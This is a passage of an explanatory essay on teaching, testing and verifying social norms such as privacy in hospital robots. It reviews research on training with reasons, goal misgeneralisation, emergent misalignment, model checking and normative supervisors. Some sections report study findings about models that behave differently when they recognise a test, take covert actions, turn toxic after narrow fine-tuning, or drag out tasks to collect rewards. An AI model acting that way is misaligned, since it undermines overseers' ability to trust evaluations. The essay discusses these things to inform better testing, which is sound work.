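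That is a large difference, given that the actions didn't change, but it doesn't prove that the reasons caused it. The rewritten responses were presumably longer, so the model had more text to learn from, and it may have learned a general habit of deliberating before acting. A fairer comparison would include a third version with equally long deliberation about something else, such as how to carry out the action.

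The training situations also closely resembled the test. The researchers therefore tried training the model to advise users who face ethical dilemmas. This produced the same improvement as before with only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), about one twenty-eighth of the data. This may be the more useful finding for a robot school, because the model became better at resisting temptation by practising giving advice to other people. Anthropic concludes that demonstrations alone are often insufficient and that principles and demonstrations seem to work best together.

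Another experiment taught models the reasons for their rules before showing them examples. In a method called model spec midtraining, Anthropic adds a stage between a model's general training and its training on examples. In this stage, the model reads varied artificial documents about its "Model Spec", the statement of how it should behave, and the reasons for its rules. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models taught in this order kept to their intended values significantly better, even in situations absent from their training. This is an ordered course of the kind the Canberra researchers had in mind, though this experiment also used a text model.

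The nearest equivalent for robots comes from Jindal and colleagues, who trained a version of Google DeepMind's planner on just 200 pairs of a rule and an image. Each pair came with an example answer in three steps: list every object, mark whether each one satisfies the rule, then point to those that do. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise the planner for pointing at a forbidden object. The trained planner broke fewer rules than any of the leading models. Its reasoning became about half as long, and its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

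This is impressive for 200 examples, but it does not settle the question about reasons. The researchers changed the examples, the written reasoning and the reward together, and the reasoning covered only how to check a rule, not why anyone would want the rule. A planner taught this way has learnt to use a checklist, which is well worth teaching, but a checklist doesn't help with an object or situation that the rule's author forgot.

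Even the checklist depends on the robot's perception. When shown the smoking rope, the trained planner marked one coil of rope on the ground as forbidden and another as safe, then pointed to the second. The researchers count this answer as a success. The planner may have described two different coils, or it may have described the same coil twice and marked it both forbidden and safe.

A hospital could run the necessary comparison with three copies of one planner. The first would get the privacy rules in its instructions, the second would train on demonstrations, and the third would train on the same demonstrations with reasons attached. The hospital would then test all three on the case of the nurses washing a patient in an open bay. The reasons may help the planner decide whether to approach, but an explanation of why the glasses matter may be of little use to an action model that turns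 images into movements.

### Is this still a classroom?

In the Canberra proposal, experts in a field would design the course. The teachers of a robot controlled by a language model are harder to identify. For ASIMOV-2.0, one model wrote the scenarios, another criticised them, and other models turned them into pictures and videos. People then supplied the right answers, with five raters for each written scenario and each video. Jindal and colleagues used the same method to produce their 200 training pairs.

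The researchers discarded cases on which the raters disagreed too much. This is sensible in a test of whether a box is too heavy, because a question without a clear answer makes a poor test. Applied to social norms, it would remove the hard cases from the training. If six nurses wanted first names used and four objected, the robot would never see the question, so it wouldn't learn that people disagree about it.

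A lesson can now be a sentence in the instructions, a recorded demonstration, a worked answer or a made-up document about why a rule exists. The developer gives most of these lessons long before the robot reaches a ward. The nurse who works beside the robot can tell it what to do but did not decide what it studied, much like someone supervising a student on a placement.

How long a nurse's correction lasts depends on where it is stored. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises that users can redirect the robot without technical language, so a nurse may be able to stop it by saying "not now, she's being washed". But redirecting a robot during a task does not necessarily teach it anything. ER 2 can take in up to 128,000 tokens at a time, shared between video and conversation. Unless someone saves the correction elsewhere, the robot may have lost it by the next shift.

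A developer could have the robot save each correction to a file and read the file whenever it starts work. The corrections would then last, and people could inspect them much as they can a norm frame. The file would need the same protection from visitors as any other list of norms.

The alternative is to collect corrections and use them to train the model further. This could spread one nurse's lesson to every robot that runs on the same model, but it could also spread one ward's customs to hospitals where they would cause offence. The lessons also would not automatically carry over to a newer model, which may be built on a different base. Corrections kept in a file could still be used with the new model, although it might interpret them differently.

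## Does passing a test show that a norm will hold in new situations?

A hospital that moves its file of corrections to a new model has to test the robot again. A pass is good evidence that a norm will hold in situations similar to those tested, but much weaker evidence that it will hold in others.

### What generalising a norm involves

Norm generalisation means applying a taught norm correctly in situations that the teaching didn't cover. The learner has to recognise whether the norm applies, act accordingly, and handle exceptions and conflicts. For example, a robot that learnt to announce itself and wait for an answer before entering a patient's private space, but practised only at closed doors, would also need to do so where there is no closed door.

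| What the robot has to do | How it could fail on the ward |
|---|---|
| Recognise the context | it drives up to a patient whom nurses are washing in an open bay |
| Apply the norm there | it identifies a drawn curtain as private, but rolls through because there is nothing to knock on |
| Withhold the norm elsewhere | it knocks at an empty linen store and waits for an answer |
| Handle an exception | it waits outside while a patient lies on the floor |
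| Handle a conflict | a patient tells it to stay out, a nurse calls for the medicine it is carrying, and it obeys whoever spoke last |

People usually manage the first step without noticing. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) lists "context-sensitive activation" among the four properties of the human norm system. The robot in the open bay has stored the norm, but nothing in the scene activates it.

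These failures need different remedies, but a single overall score doesn't show which of them occurred. Many tests also consist mostly of questions with the same right answer. If that answer is always "knock", a robot that knocks even at linen storerooms gets full marks.

### The letter and the spirit

A robot can also follow a norm exactly and still miss its purpose, which Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, call its spirit. They give the example of a parent who obeys "do not leave your kids unattended" by keeping the children on a leash, which no law forbids. Their hospital example is a robot that stops in the middle of a busy corridor to return a greeting. The robot that shouts its name outside every room at three in the morning makes the same mistake.

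Such behaviour is hard to correct because it breaks no rule. People roll their eyes or lose some trust in the robot, but they may not give the explicit grades that some programs learn from.

Adding conditions to the rule helps only up to a point. Arnold and Scheutz describe the contexts of a norm as a "cluster concept", meaning that the instances overlap but no one feature is common to all of them. A patient on a ward may want privacy when she is being washed, when a doctor is whispering to her or when she is crying, and no single visible feature identifies all three situations. A context can also extend from one place to another. If paramedics carry someone out through a library and a bookshop, people in both places should make way, but an electrician in the middle of a critical repair should keep working.

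Arnold and Scheutz divide the task into four learning problems:

1. Learn which situations count as which context.
2. Learn which norms apply in that context, in an explicit form.
3. Learn which of those norms to follow when they can't all be met.
4. Learn which permitted actions best achieve the goal.

They consider only the fourth solved. They also doubt that human ratings could teach the rest, and ask whether teaching "show her some respect" would take 100 examples, 1,000 or more. Their October 2023 paper argues this without an experiment. Language models can now answer many questions about respect sensibly in conversation, which weakens the claim that such norms can't be learned from data. The evidence on whether the models act on those answers is worse.

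### How much is a clean record worth?

Suppose a robot has the same chance, p, of violating a norm in every test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it gets through n tests without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the real failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n clean tests would have been less than 5%.

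| Tests without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | What that allows at 200 room entries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 20 intrusions a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five days |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 every fifty days |

The real violation rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests haven't shown that. At two minutes each, 30,000 tests would take a physical robot 1,000 hours. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a robot with one violation needs about 470 tests to support the same claim as 300 tests without one.

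Retakes weaken the evidence from a pass further. A robot that violates the norm 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a violation. If it can take the test ten times and keep the best result, its chance of at least one run without violations rises to about 40%. These figures also assume that the trials are independent. Three hundred deliveries to one simulated patient in one room are not, so they count as far fewer than 300 tests of how the robot behaves around patients.

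More basically, the bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose one room entry in 1,000 involves a patient being washed in an open bay, and the robot always intrudes there but never anywhere else. An examination of 300 randomly chosen entries has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of including no such case. The robot would then pass, and the bound would be correct because the robot's overall violation rate is only 0.1%, but it would still intrude on every patient being washed in an open bay.

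The hospital could run 300 tests in each context, but the number of contexts would soon outgrow any feasible testing because it doubles with each yes-or-no feature, such as whether a visitor is present or the patient is awake. Ten features produce 1,024 combinations and would require about 307,000 tests. Twenty would require more than 300 million. A designer can merge combinations that make no moral difference, but must first decide which features matter, and the examination was supposed to check whether the robot could identify those features. A mathematical proof could cover untested cases if its model of the ward is right.

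A test score can be badly misleading when the test resembles the training, as robot-control models have shown. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined LIBERO, a popular benchmark whose test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in where objects start. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time failed almost completely when the researchers moved the objects further or slightly changed the task. When asked to pick up salad dressing, a simulated robot picked up the alphabet soup that had replaced it. When the dressing was removed without a replacement, the robot grasped at the air. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

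The usual LIBERO test has 50 attempts per task, so even a perfect score would put an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, and only for almost the same scene. When the objects were moved, pi0.5, the newest of the three models, still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks, while the other two never succeeded. So the models differ in how well they generalise, which the standard score did not show.

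### The right skill and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) defined goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a learner earns little reward in a new setting because it acts capably but appears to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. This is harder to notice than a robot grasping at the air. They argue that it may also be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can get further in pursuing the wrong goal.

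Their best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

The reward function was correct, because only the coin earned points. But "get the coin" and "go right" always earned exactly the same score, so nothing in training favoured the first. Testing on any number of new levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have distinguished them either. Similarly, the hospital robot might train in 10,000 different simulated rooms and still learn only about doors if every private moment took place behind one.

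In CoinRun, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares the game's name, reports that an agent using a different algorithm learnt the right goal. The agent continued to learn in the new levels but received no reward information there.

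That is encouraging for a curriculum designer, who could easily add a few open bays to the lessons. But the 2% figure may not hold in other settings. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where the goal was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region. The researchers also knew which coincidence to break up, whereas a ward designer has to think of the open bay first, and there will be other coincidences that nobody has noticed.

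A learner's choice can be arbitrary. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases the researchers counted, although nobody had decided that colour should matter more than shape.

These agents played games, but the same weakness appears in the models that move robots. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that small differences in camera position, background or task setup in the demonstrations can become cues for what to do, and that a robot relying on these cues ignores its instructions when the cues change. If a hospital filmed all its demonstrations of knocking in the morning and all its emergencies at night, the robot might learn to enter without knocking after dark. This example is a guess, because the research covers handling objects rather than following norms, but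 a hospital could easily create such a pattern by accident.

### When a lesson spreads too far

A language model may also learn more from training than its trainers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also behaved in toxic ways on prompts unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when a request for insecure code had an educational purpose.

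The second control matters most to teachers because roughly the same lesson had a different effect when the model was given a legitimate reason for it. This fits Anthropic's finding that training on reasons changes how a lesson generalises, though neither experiment shows how the reason produces this effect.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists later studies that reproduced this spread of misbehaviour with other training material, including bad medical advice, and in several types of model. It also cites the objection that training only on narrow data does not realistically represent how developers train models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions, so a short test could miss it.

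In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the harm, and the model then resisted another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could corrupt the model again. Someone who corrects a robot and sees it improve should therefore check what else differed between the old lessons and the new ones.

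The evidence closest to robots comes from Gulati and Raval (2026), who trained a small vision-language model on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated things (*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*). On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, the model scored 71 on questions with images and 41 on text-only questions. These scores count the worst of three answers to each question, so typical behaviour was presumably better. The paper also reports that a training set with only 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.12, but it gives the same figure and margin of error for a different experiment, so one of them may be a copying error.

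If the gap between images and text holds for robots, a hospital that tested its robot by conversation would underestimate the damage. But no robot acted in any of these experiments, so it is conjecture that a robot taught to skip one courtesy, such as knocking in intensive care, would become careless about others. Checking is straightforward, and after any further training the hospital should retest the robot on the norms it did not mean to change as well as the one it did.

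### Recognising the examination

A robot could also pass because it behaves better when it recognises a test. Language models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is roughly how often a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

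Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models use this ability unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. In that study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often the model took covert actions.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on the size of this effect. One group found that thoughts about being tested had little effect on openly available reasoning models, while another found that they made a model called Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because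 the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A test can overestimate or underestimate how well a robot will follow a norm in new situations. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. For example, a hospital robot might push past a simulated patient but be careful with a real one.

A robot's planner is often a vision-language model, so it can probably tell a computer-generated ward from a camera image of a real one. It is not known whether it would act differently in the computer-generated ward. A hospital could compare the same tasks in the simulator, in an announced examination and during ordinary supervised work. If the robot announced itself 99% of the time in the simulator and the examination but 90% of the time during ordinary work, the examination result would not reliably predict its ordinary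 behaviour, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Designing a better examination

The simplest improvement is to test the robot in some contexts that the lessons left out, such as the open bay or a phone call that the robot can overhear. Someone other than the teacher should write the questions about these contexts. Once engineers have corrected the robot's behaviour in one of them, that context has become part of the course, and they need to replace it in the examination.

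*NormAct* comes closest to a test of this kind for robots. It has 550 simulated scenes, each with an ordinary goal and both a polite and an impolite way to reach it. The planner works from the robot's view of the scene and chooses a sequence of actions, but its instructions don't mention the norm. Across all eleven types of task, three leading models achieved the goal in 67.4% of attempts and complied with the norm in 24.7%. The dishwashing task, where planners never complied, was an extreme case.

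The researchers repeated every scene, giving the planner more help. A broad hint, such as a reminder of traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. Stating the rule about staying out of private rooms raised compliance with it from 0.7% to 71.3%. So in many scenes the planner could act on the norm but had not recognised that it applied. Testing the same scene with and without the rule separates failures to recognise a norm from failures to act on it, which a single score would combine.

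Describing the relevant facts in the scene to one planner, Gemini 3 Pro, without giving it a rule, raised its compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large collection raised compliance only to 24.5%, although nobody checked that those norms were relevant. This suggests that a robot with this kind of planner needs fewer lessons on rules and more on noticing relevant facts.

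The researchers then trained a small model, NormPredictor, on separate images paired with descriptions of the visible evidence and the norm that went with it. On the benchmark's scenes, which were excluded from training, it named the right norm 67.3% of the time, and its hints raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2%. This is progress on unseen scenes with a simulated robot, but the training images may still have shown the same kinds of situation, such as other queues and private rooms. If so, the result doesn't show that what the model learned would carry over to an open bay.

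When NormPredictor based its hints on the goal alone, without the scene, Gemini complied 36.7% of the time, more than it did without hints. But it both complied and finished the task in only 15.8% of scenes, compared with 19.5% without hints. An examiner therefore has to check whether a robot does both in the same scene. Every scene in *NormAct* has a norm that applies, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot can set a norm aside when it doesn't apply.

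Paired cases would test that. The examiner builds two scenes that differ in one morally relevant feature and awards a mark only if the robot handles both correctly:

| First scene | Second scene | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| behind a closed door, a patient is asleep in bed | behind the same door, a patient has collapsed | wait, then go in |
| nurses wash a patient in an open bay | nurses change an empty bed in the same bay | stay back, then go ahead |
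| a visitor asks what medicine a patient takes | the patient asks about her own medicine | refuse, then answer |
| someone has drawn a blue curtain | someone has drawn a green curtain | the same both times |

A robot that always holds back would get half of the first six scenes right but none of the first three pairs. The curtains instead test whether the robot ignores a feature that has no moral importance. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) suggests a similar separation for physical skill, with separate measures for whether the robot carried out a movement and whether it acted on the right object. A robot that drops the cup in the correct room needs a different lesson from one that delivers it neatly to the wrong patient.

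Examiners can also ask for reasons. Arnold and Scheutz want agents to give reasons that other people can test and correct, including what the agent would have done in different circumstances. Since a language model's explanation may have played no part in its decision, examiners should use the explanation to predict what the robot will do, then test the prediction. If the robot says it stayed back because the patient was undressed, they can repeat the scene with the patient dressed and see whether the robot comes closer. A wrong prediction shows that the explanation is unreliable, though a correct one doesn't prove that the robot understands privacy.

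The examiner should also try to talk the robot out of the norm. Arnold and Scheutz note that people excuse violations by claiming nobody will get hurt, or that a higher purpose requires them. A visitor who wants the robot to enter a closed room with her might say the patient is her sister and won't mind. The robot has to accept a good reason, such as a call for help from inside, without accepting every reason someone offers.

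### From the examination to the ward

Even a well-designed test omits situations its designers didn't foresee. In *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot*, a May 2026 interview in Nautilus, ETH Zurich robotics researcher Sharmita Dey names teaching norms across cultures and contexts as one of the biggest design challenges, along with generalising to human behaviour that the robot hasn't seen. She adds that data on physical interaction is tedious to collect, whereas language models can be trained on text from the internet.

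Dey would first train the robot on controlled experiences, then let it work in the real world and retrain it on what happens there, while people supervise the data it learns from. She expects this to prevent many problems, but not all. A hospital could follow that order by moving the robot from a simulator to an empty ward, then to a few willing patients with a nurse close enough to stop it, and only later to night shifts.

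Supervised work also improves the statistics because cases occur in their natural proportions. At 40 deliveries a day, the robot would reach 300 in about a week and 30,000 in about two years. The resulting evidence would apply only to that ward, and only if the nurse records every violation, including near misses where she stepped in. Each retraining update may also change how the robot behaves, so deliveries completed without a violation before an update are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

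## Can compliance with a norm be proved or enforced?

A robot could make deliveries for two years without violating a norm and still violate one in a situation that hadn't come up before. Formal verification can cover such situations because it proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model includes. If engineers can't verify the robot's controller, they can check each action against written norms before the robot carries it out.

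### A proof in six states

Model checking is a form of verification in which a program searches every state that a system can reach. Suppose the norm is "never enter an occupied room without permission" and the ward has one room. The robot follows a hand-written rule: go in if the room is empty or the patient has given permission, and otherwise ask. Permission lapses when either of them leaves. That gives six possible states:

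| State | Robot | Room | Robot's next move | What the patient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corridor | empty | enters → 4 | arrives → 2 |
| 2 | corridor | occupied, no permission | asks → 3 if yes, 2 if no | leaves → 1 |
| 3 | corridor | occupied, permission | enters → 5 | leaves → 1 |
| 4 | room | empty | leaves → 1 | arrives → 6 |
| 5 | room | occupied, permission | leaves → 2 | leaves → 4 |
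| 6 | room | occupied, no permission | leaves → 2 | leaves → 4 |

The checker starts at state 1 and follows every arrow until it finds no new states. It reaches all six. The robot enters the room only from state 1, where the room is empty, and from state 3, where it has permission. The norm therefore holds however long the robot works and in whatever order the patient comes and goes. Engineers would write the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not":

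□ ¬(enter ∧ occupied ∧ ¬permission)

If the hospital had written "never *be in* an occupied room without permission", the proof would fail. The checker would return the counterexample 1 → 4 → 6, in which the robot enters an empty room and the patient comes back. This may be acceptable if the robot then leaves, but the staff would have to decide, and they may not have considered the case before.

The table treats occupancy as a fact, but a real robot must infer it from sensor readings. If a sensor can miss a patient under a blanket, the robot may go straight in from state 2, so the model needs an arrow from state 2 to state 6 and the norm no longer holds. If the robot comes to 100 occupied rooms a day and misses 1 patient in 100, then despite the proof it will intrude about once a day.

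The model also assumes that looking and entering happen in one step. On a real ward, a patient could come out of the bathroom while the robot is opening the door. Engineers can add such details, but the model grows quickly. Each room can be empty, occupied with permission or occupied without it, so twenty rooms have 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations. It would be more sensible to check one room and argue separately that the rooms don't affect one another.

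### Verifying a robot's ethical reasoning

Researchers have applied model checking to programs that reason about ethics. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a model of an "ethical consequence engine", which chooses actions by ranking first the individuals affected and then the outcomes. The researchers verified that the engine chooses actions that keep people from harm whenever it can. But it judges a given outcome equally bad in all circumstances. The researchers acknowledge that this is too simple for many situations, especially when a robot in someone's home must weigh privacy against a need to report something.

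*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with JUNO, a program that runs a smart home. JUNO has default values and a list of contexts. Each context has a guard, which is a logical formula that is true when the context applies, and an update that changes some of the values. In one example, switching off the lights earns 1 point for saving electricity. Poor visibility subtracts 10 points in the evening but none at night, when people are asleep. The total is therefore 1 − 10 = −9 in the evening and 1 at night, so JUNO switches the lights off only at night.

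Several contexts can apply at once, but JUNO requires that they never give different values to the same thing. On a hospital ward, "night" might make noise very bad while "emergency" makes it harmless. A designer would have to settle this conflict in advance, for instance by limiting the first context to nights without an emergency. Dennis and colleagues left conflicting contexts to later work.

JUNO has a utilitarian version and a Kantian one, which rejects any action that uses a person merely as a means to an end. When noisy children disturbed a parent, the utilitarian home switched on the games console to quieten them, whether the parent wanted to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian home did so only when the parent wanted to wrap presents, because the children would benefit from those.

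For both versions, the researchers proved that the home responds to a fire:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

Here B means that the program believes something, D means that it has attempted an action, and ◇ means "eventually". The checker tried every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they could change, so the proof rules out, for example, a home that keeps the children at the console during a house fire.

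The proof is a real result, but it doesn't show that the home will evacuate people in a fire. If the smoke detector fails, the program never believes there is a fire, so the formula stays true even though the residents are in danger. The formula also covers only the attempt to evacuate, not its success, and "eventually" sets no deadline, whereas a hospital would want "within ten seconds". JUNO is a program for a house, so the proof doesn't cover a robot's wheels or arms.

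In the seminar report *Ethics and Trust* (edited by Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019), Louise Dennis tentatively sorted the provable properties of such systems into three groups. The first concerns whether the program always makes the best choice according to its own ethical theory, the second consists of "sanity checks" such as the one about the fire, and the third concerns specific scenarios. A proof from the first group would hold even for a robot with appalling rules, as long as it applied them faithfully. The sanity checks are therefore more useful to a hospital, although they catch only the mistakes that someone thought to look for.

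*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that a system still needs verification even when the people affected have approved its rules. It also suggests that a system that learns its users' values could store them as symbols, recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag preferences that look wrong. A hospital could do this with the file of nurses' corrections. If a nurse told the robot never to enter a certain room at night, rechecking could show that the robot would now leave a patient who fell there on the floor.

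### Why learned policies are harder

The robot in the six-state model has one readable move for each state, but a learned policy may be a neural network that turns a camera image into an action. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. A proof can treat many images together, but somebody still has to define which of them show an occupied room, and the robot had to learn from examples because nobody could write that definition.

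Retraining also makes compliance harder to prove. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement‑learning policies* that when designers build norms into what an agent learns, they have to retrain it from scratch to change a norm. Any proof about the old policy would no longer apply.

A common response is to leave the policy unverified and restrict what it can do. In "shielding", engineers write a safety condition in temporal logic and, before the agent starts, compute a filter that keeps the agent out of unsafe states. Neufeld and colleagues prefer to check actions while the agent is running, so that people can change the norms at any time. They also want to handle duties that arise only after a violation, such as, on a ward, "if you have walked in on a patient, apologise and leave". The temporal logic used for shields can't express such duties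 properly.

### A supervisor that checks every action

Their device is the normative supervisor, which Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After he eats a "power pellet", the ghosts are briefly scared and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" norm that forbids this. At every step of the game, the process runs as follows:

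1. The agent works out where everything is and lists the moves open to it.
2. A translator turns this information into logical facts and adds "counts as" rules. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is close enough to the next square north.
3. A theorem prover combines these with the norm and concludes that moving north is forbidden.
4. The supervisor deletes the forbidden moves, and the learned policy chooses the most rewarding of the others.
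5. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor gives each one a score, the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates. It allows the highest-scoring move and saves a report of the violation.

The prover uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. For example, the ban on entering should not apply when a patient has fallen. The logic also records the reasoning behind each conclusion, so a nurse could find out which rule kept the robot outside.

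The scoring in step 5 is cruder because it counts norms without weighing them. An option that broke one rule against injuring people could score better than an option that broke two rules about noise. A hospital would need a better measure for its most serious cases.

Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games under each condition. These are the results for a player that had learnt to hunt scared ghosts:

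| Norms enforced | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The vegan norm lowered the average score by 292 points, or 19%, almost entirely because the player stopped eating ghosts. The unsupervised player ate 1.7 ghosts per game, worth 340 points. The supervised player made up about 50 of those points by winning five more games in 100, since a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss. It otherwise played about as well as before, which is what one would want from a supervisor.

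The counts of zero violations are less conclusive. A player that completes 100 games without a violation could still break the norm in up to 3% of games. The researchers expected fairly regular violations of the vegan norm, because two ghosts can trap the player between them. Another player, which had learnt to avoid all ghosts, still ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game under supervision.

Their violation reports also showed a subtler failure, in which the player ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same step. The ghost wasn't scared before the move, so the supervisor had no reason to forbid it. The researchers identified four places where the player might be unable to comply and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. That removed the remaining violations, but the share of games won fell from 94% to 87%. With only 100 games in each condition, that drop could be due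 to chance.

### Planning around a norm

In that case, people studied the reports and wrote a new rule, because the player couldn't learn to avoid the traps itself. Neufeld (2024) acknowledges this limit in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. The supervisor is separate from the policy, so the agent can't take norms into account when it plans, and its behaviour under supervision is no longer optimal. For example, a hospital robot might drive to the far end of an empty bay, which is permitted, and then be unable to leave without intruding because nurses have started washing a patient between it and the exit.

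The robot may also deviate from an action after the supervisor has checked it. The 2019 seminar report notes that many robots have low-level obstacle avoidance that overrides their explicit reasoning. For example, the supervisor could approve a drive down the corridor, and the robot could then swerve around a trolley and through a curtain.

Researchers can build norms into an agent's training so that it can plan around them. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) write each norm as a precise description of what would violate it. A small program checks for violations, and the agent loses points whenever one occurs. They penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance because an earlier study found that an agent rewarded for complying may drag out its task to collect more rewards.

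They trained Pac-Man players with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO, and averaged each result over 20 separately trained players with 10,000 games each. Without norms, the players ate more than 3.6 ghosts per game. With the vegan norm, DQN players ate about one ghost every 110 games and PPO players about one every 210. Average scores fell by more than 40%, again mostly because the players gave up the points for ghosts.

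That very low rate is a measurement, not a guarantee, and it depends on how well the learner copes with the norms. The researchers also tested two conflicting norms, a stronger duty to eat a ghost early in the game and a weaker ban on eating any ghosts. PPO players failed to meet the stronger duty in about 4% of games and won 82%, while DQN players failed to meet it in 41% and won 18%.

A large enough reward can again outweigh the penalty for violating a norm. Ranking the norms strictly above the task would prevent this, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that a self-driving car whose first priority was to avoid any risk of collision would stay in the garage. Likewise, a hospital robot that ranked "never intrude" above everything else would never leave its charging station, because any trip carries some risk of intruding. They therefore accept slightly more violations of an important norm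 if this greatly improves compliance with a lesser one. A hospital would have to decide how many extra violations it could tolerate, and of which norms.

Other recent work tries to correct a trained policy while changing as few of its decisions as possible. According to Neufeld and colleagues, a 2025 version works with deep reinforcement learning, but it needs an abstract model of the environment and covers only duties to keep a condition true over a period. Their own method assumes correct labels for each state, such as which ghost the player has just eaten. They call this a strong assumption for many real problems and suggest that object recognition could provide the labels. On a ward, the labels would then depend on the camera that missed the patient under the blanket.

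### Who writes the norm down?

Every method so far starts from a norm that somebody has already made precise. Neufeld's 2024 paper uses patient privacy to illustrate the gap between a general norm and a precise one. A ban on violating privacy forbids opening a particular file only if the system also has a rule that opening that file counts as violating privacy.

A designer who wants the hospital robot to respect privacy has to write many such rules. For example, rolling through a drawn curtain counts as entering a room, and naming a medicine within a visitor's hearing counts as disclosing it. If nobody writes a rule for a patient being washed in an open bay, the supervisor lets the robot drive up to her and records no violation. In Pac-Man, the game registered every ghost the player ate, so the researchers could find the gap in their rules afterwards. The ward has no such record, so the gap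 would be found only if someone complained.

Professional codes are not much help in proving or enforcing compliance. Abeer Dyoub, another participant in the 2019 seminar, observed that their rules are abstract and use terms that can mean different things in different contexts. Andrea Aler Tubella presented a "Glass Box" approach, which translates values into checkable limits on a system's inputs and outputs. As long as the system stays within those limits, its owners can guarantee that it adheres to the value in that context. But if the value is translated poorly, this guarantee gives false reassurance.

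Supporters of verification reasonably reply that many of the most dangerous violations are easy to state. A hospital doesn't need a theory of respect to require that the code on a patient's wristband match the label on the medicine, that the robot's arm move slowly when anyone is within a metre, and that the robot never enter an operating theatre. Thomas Powers argued at the seminar for starting with "coded ethics", accepted moral rules for specific contexts, which engineers add whenever a new capability threatens a value such as safety or privacy.

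I̶t also helps that a hospital can change the ward to suit the norm.
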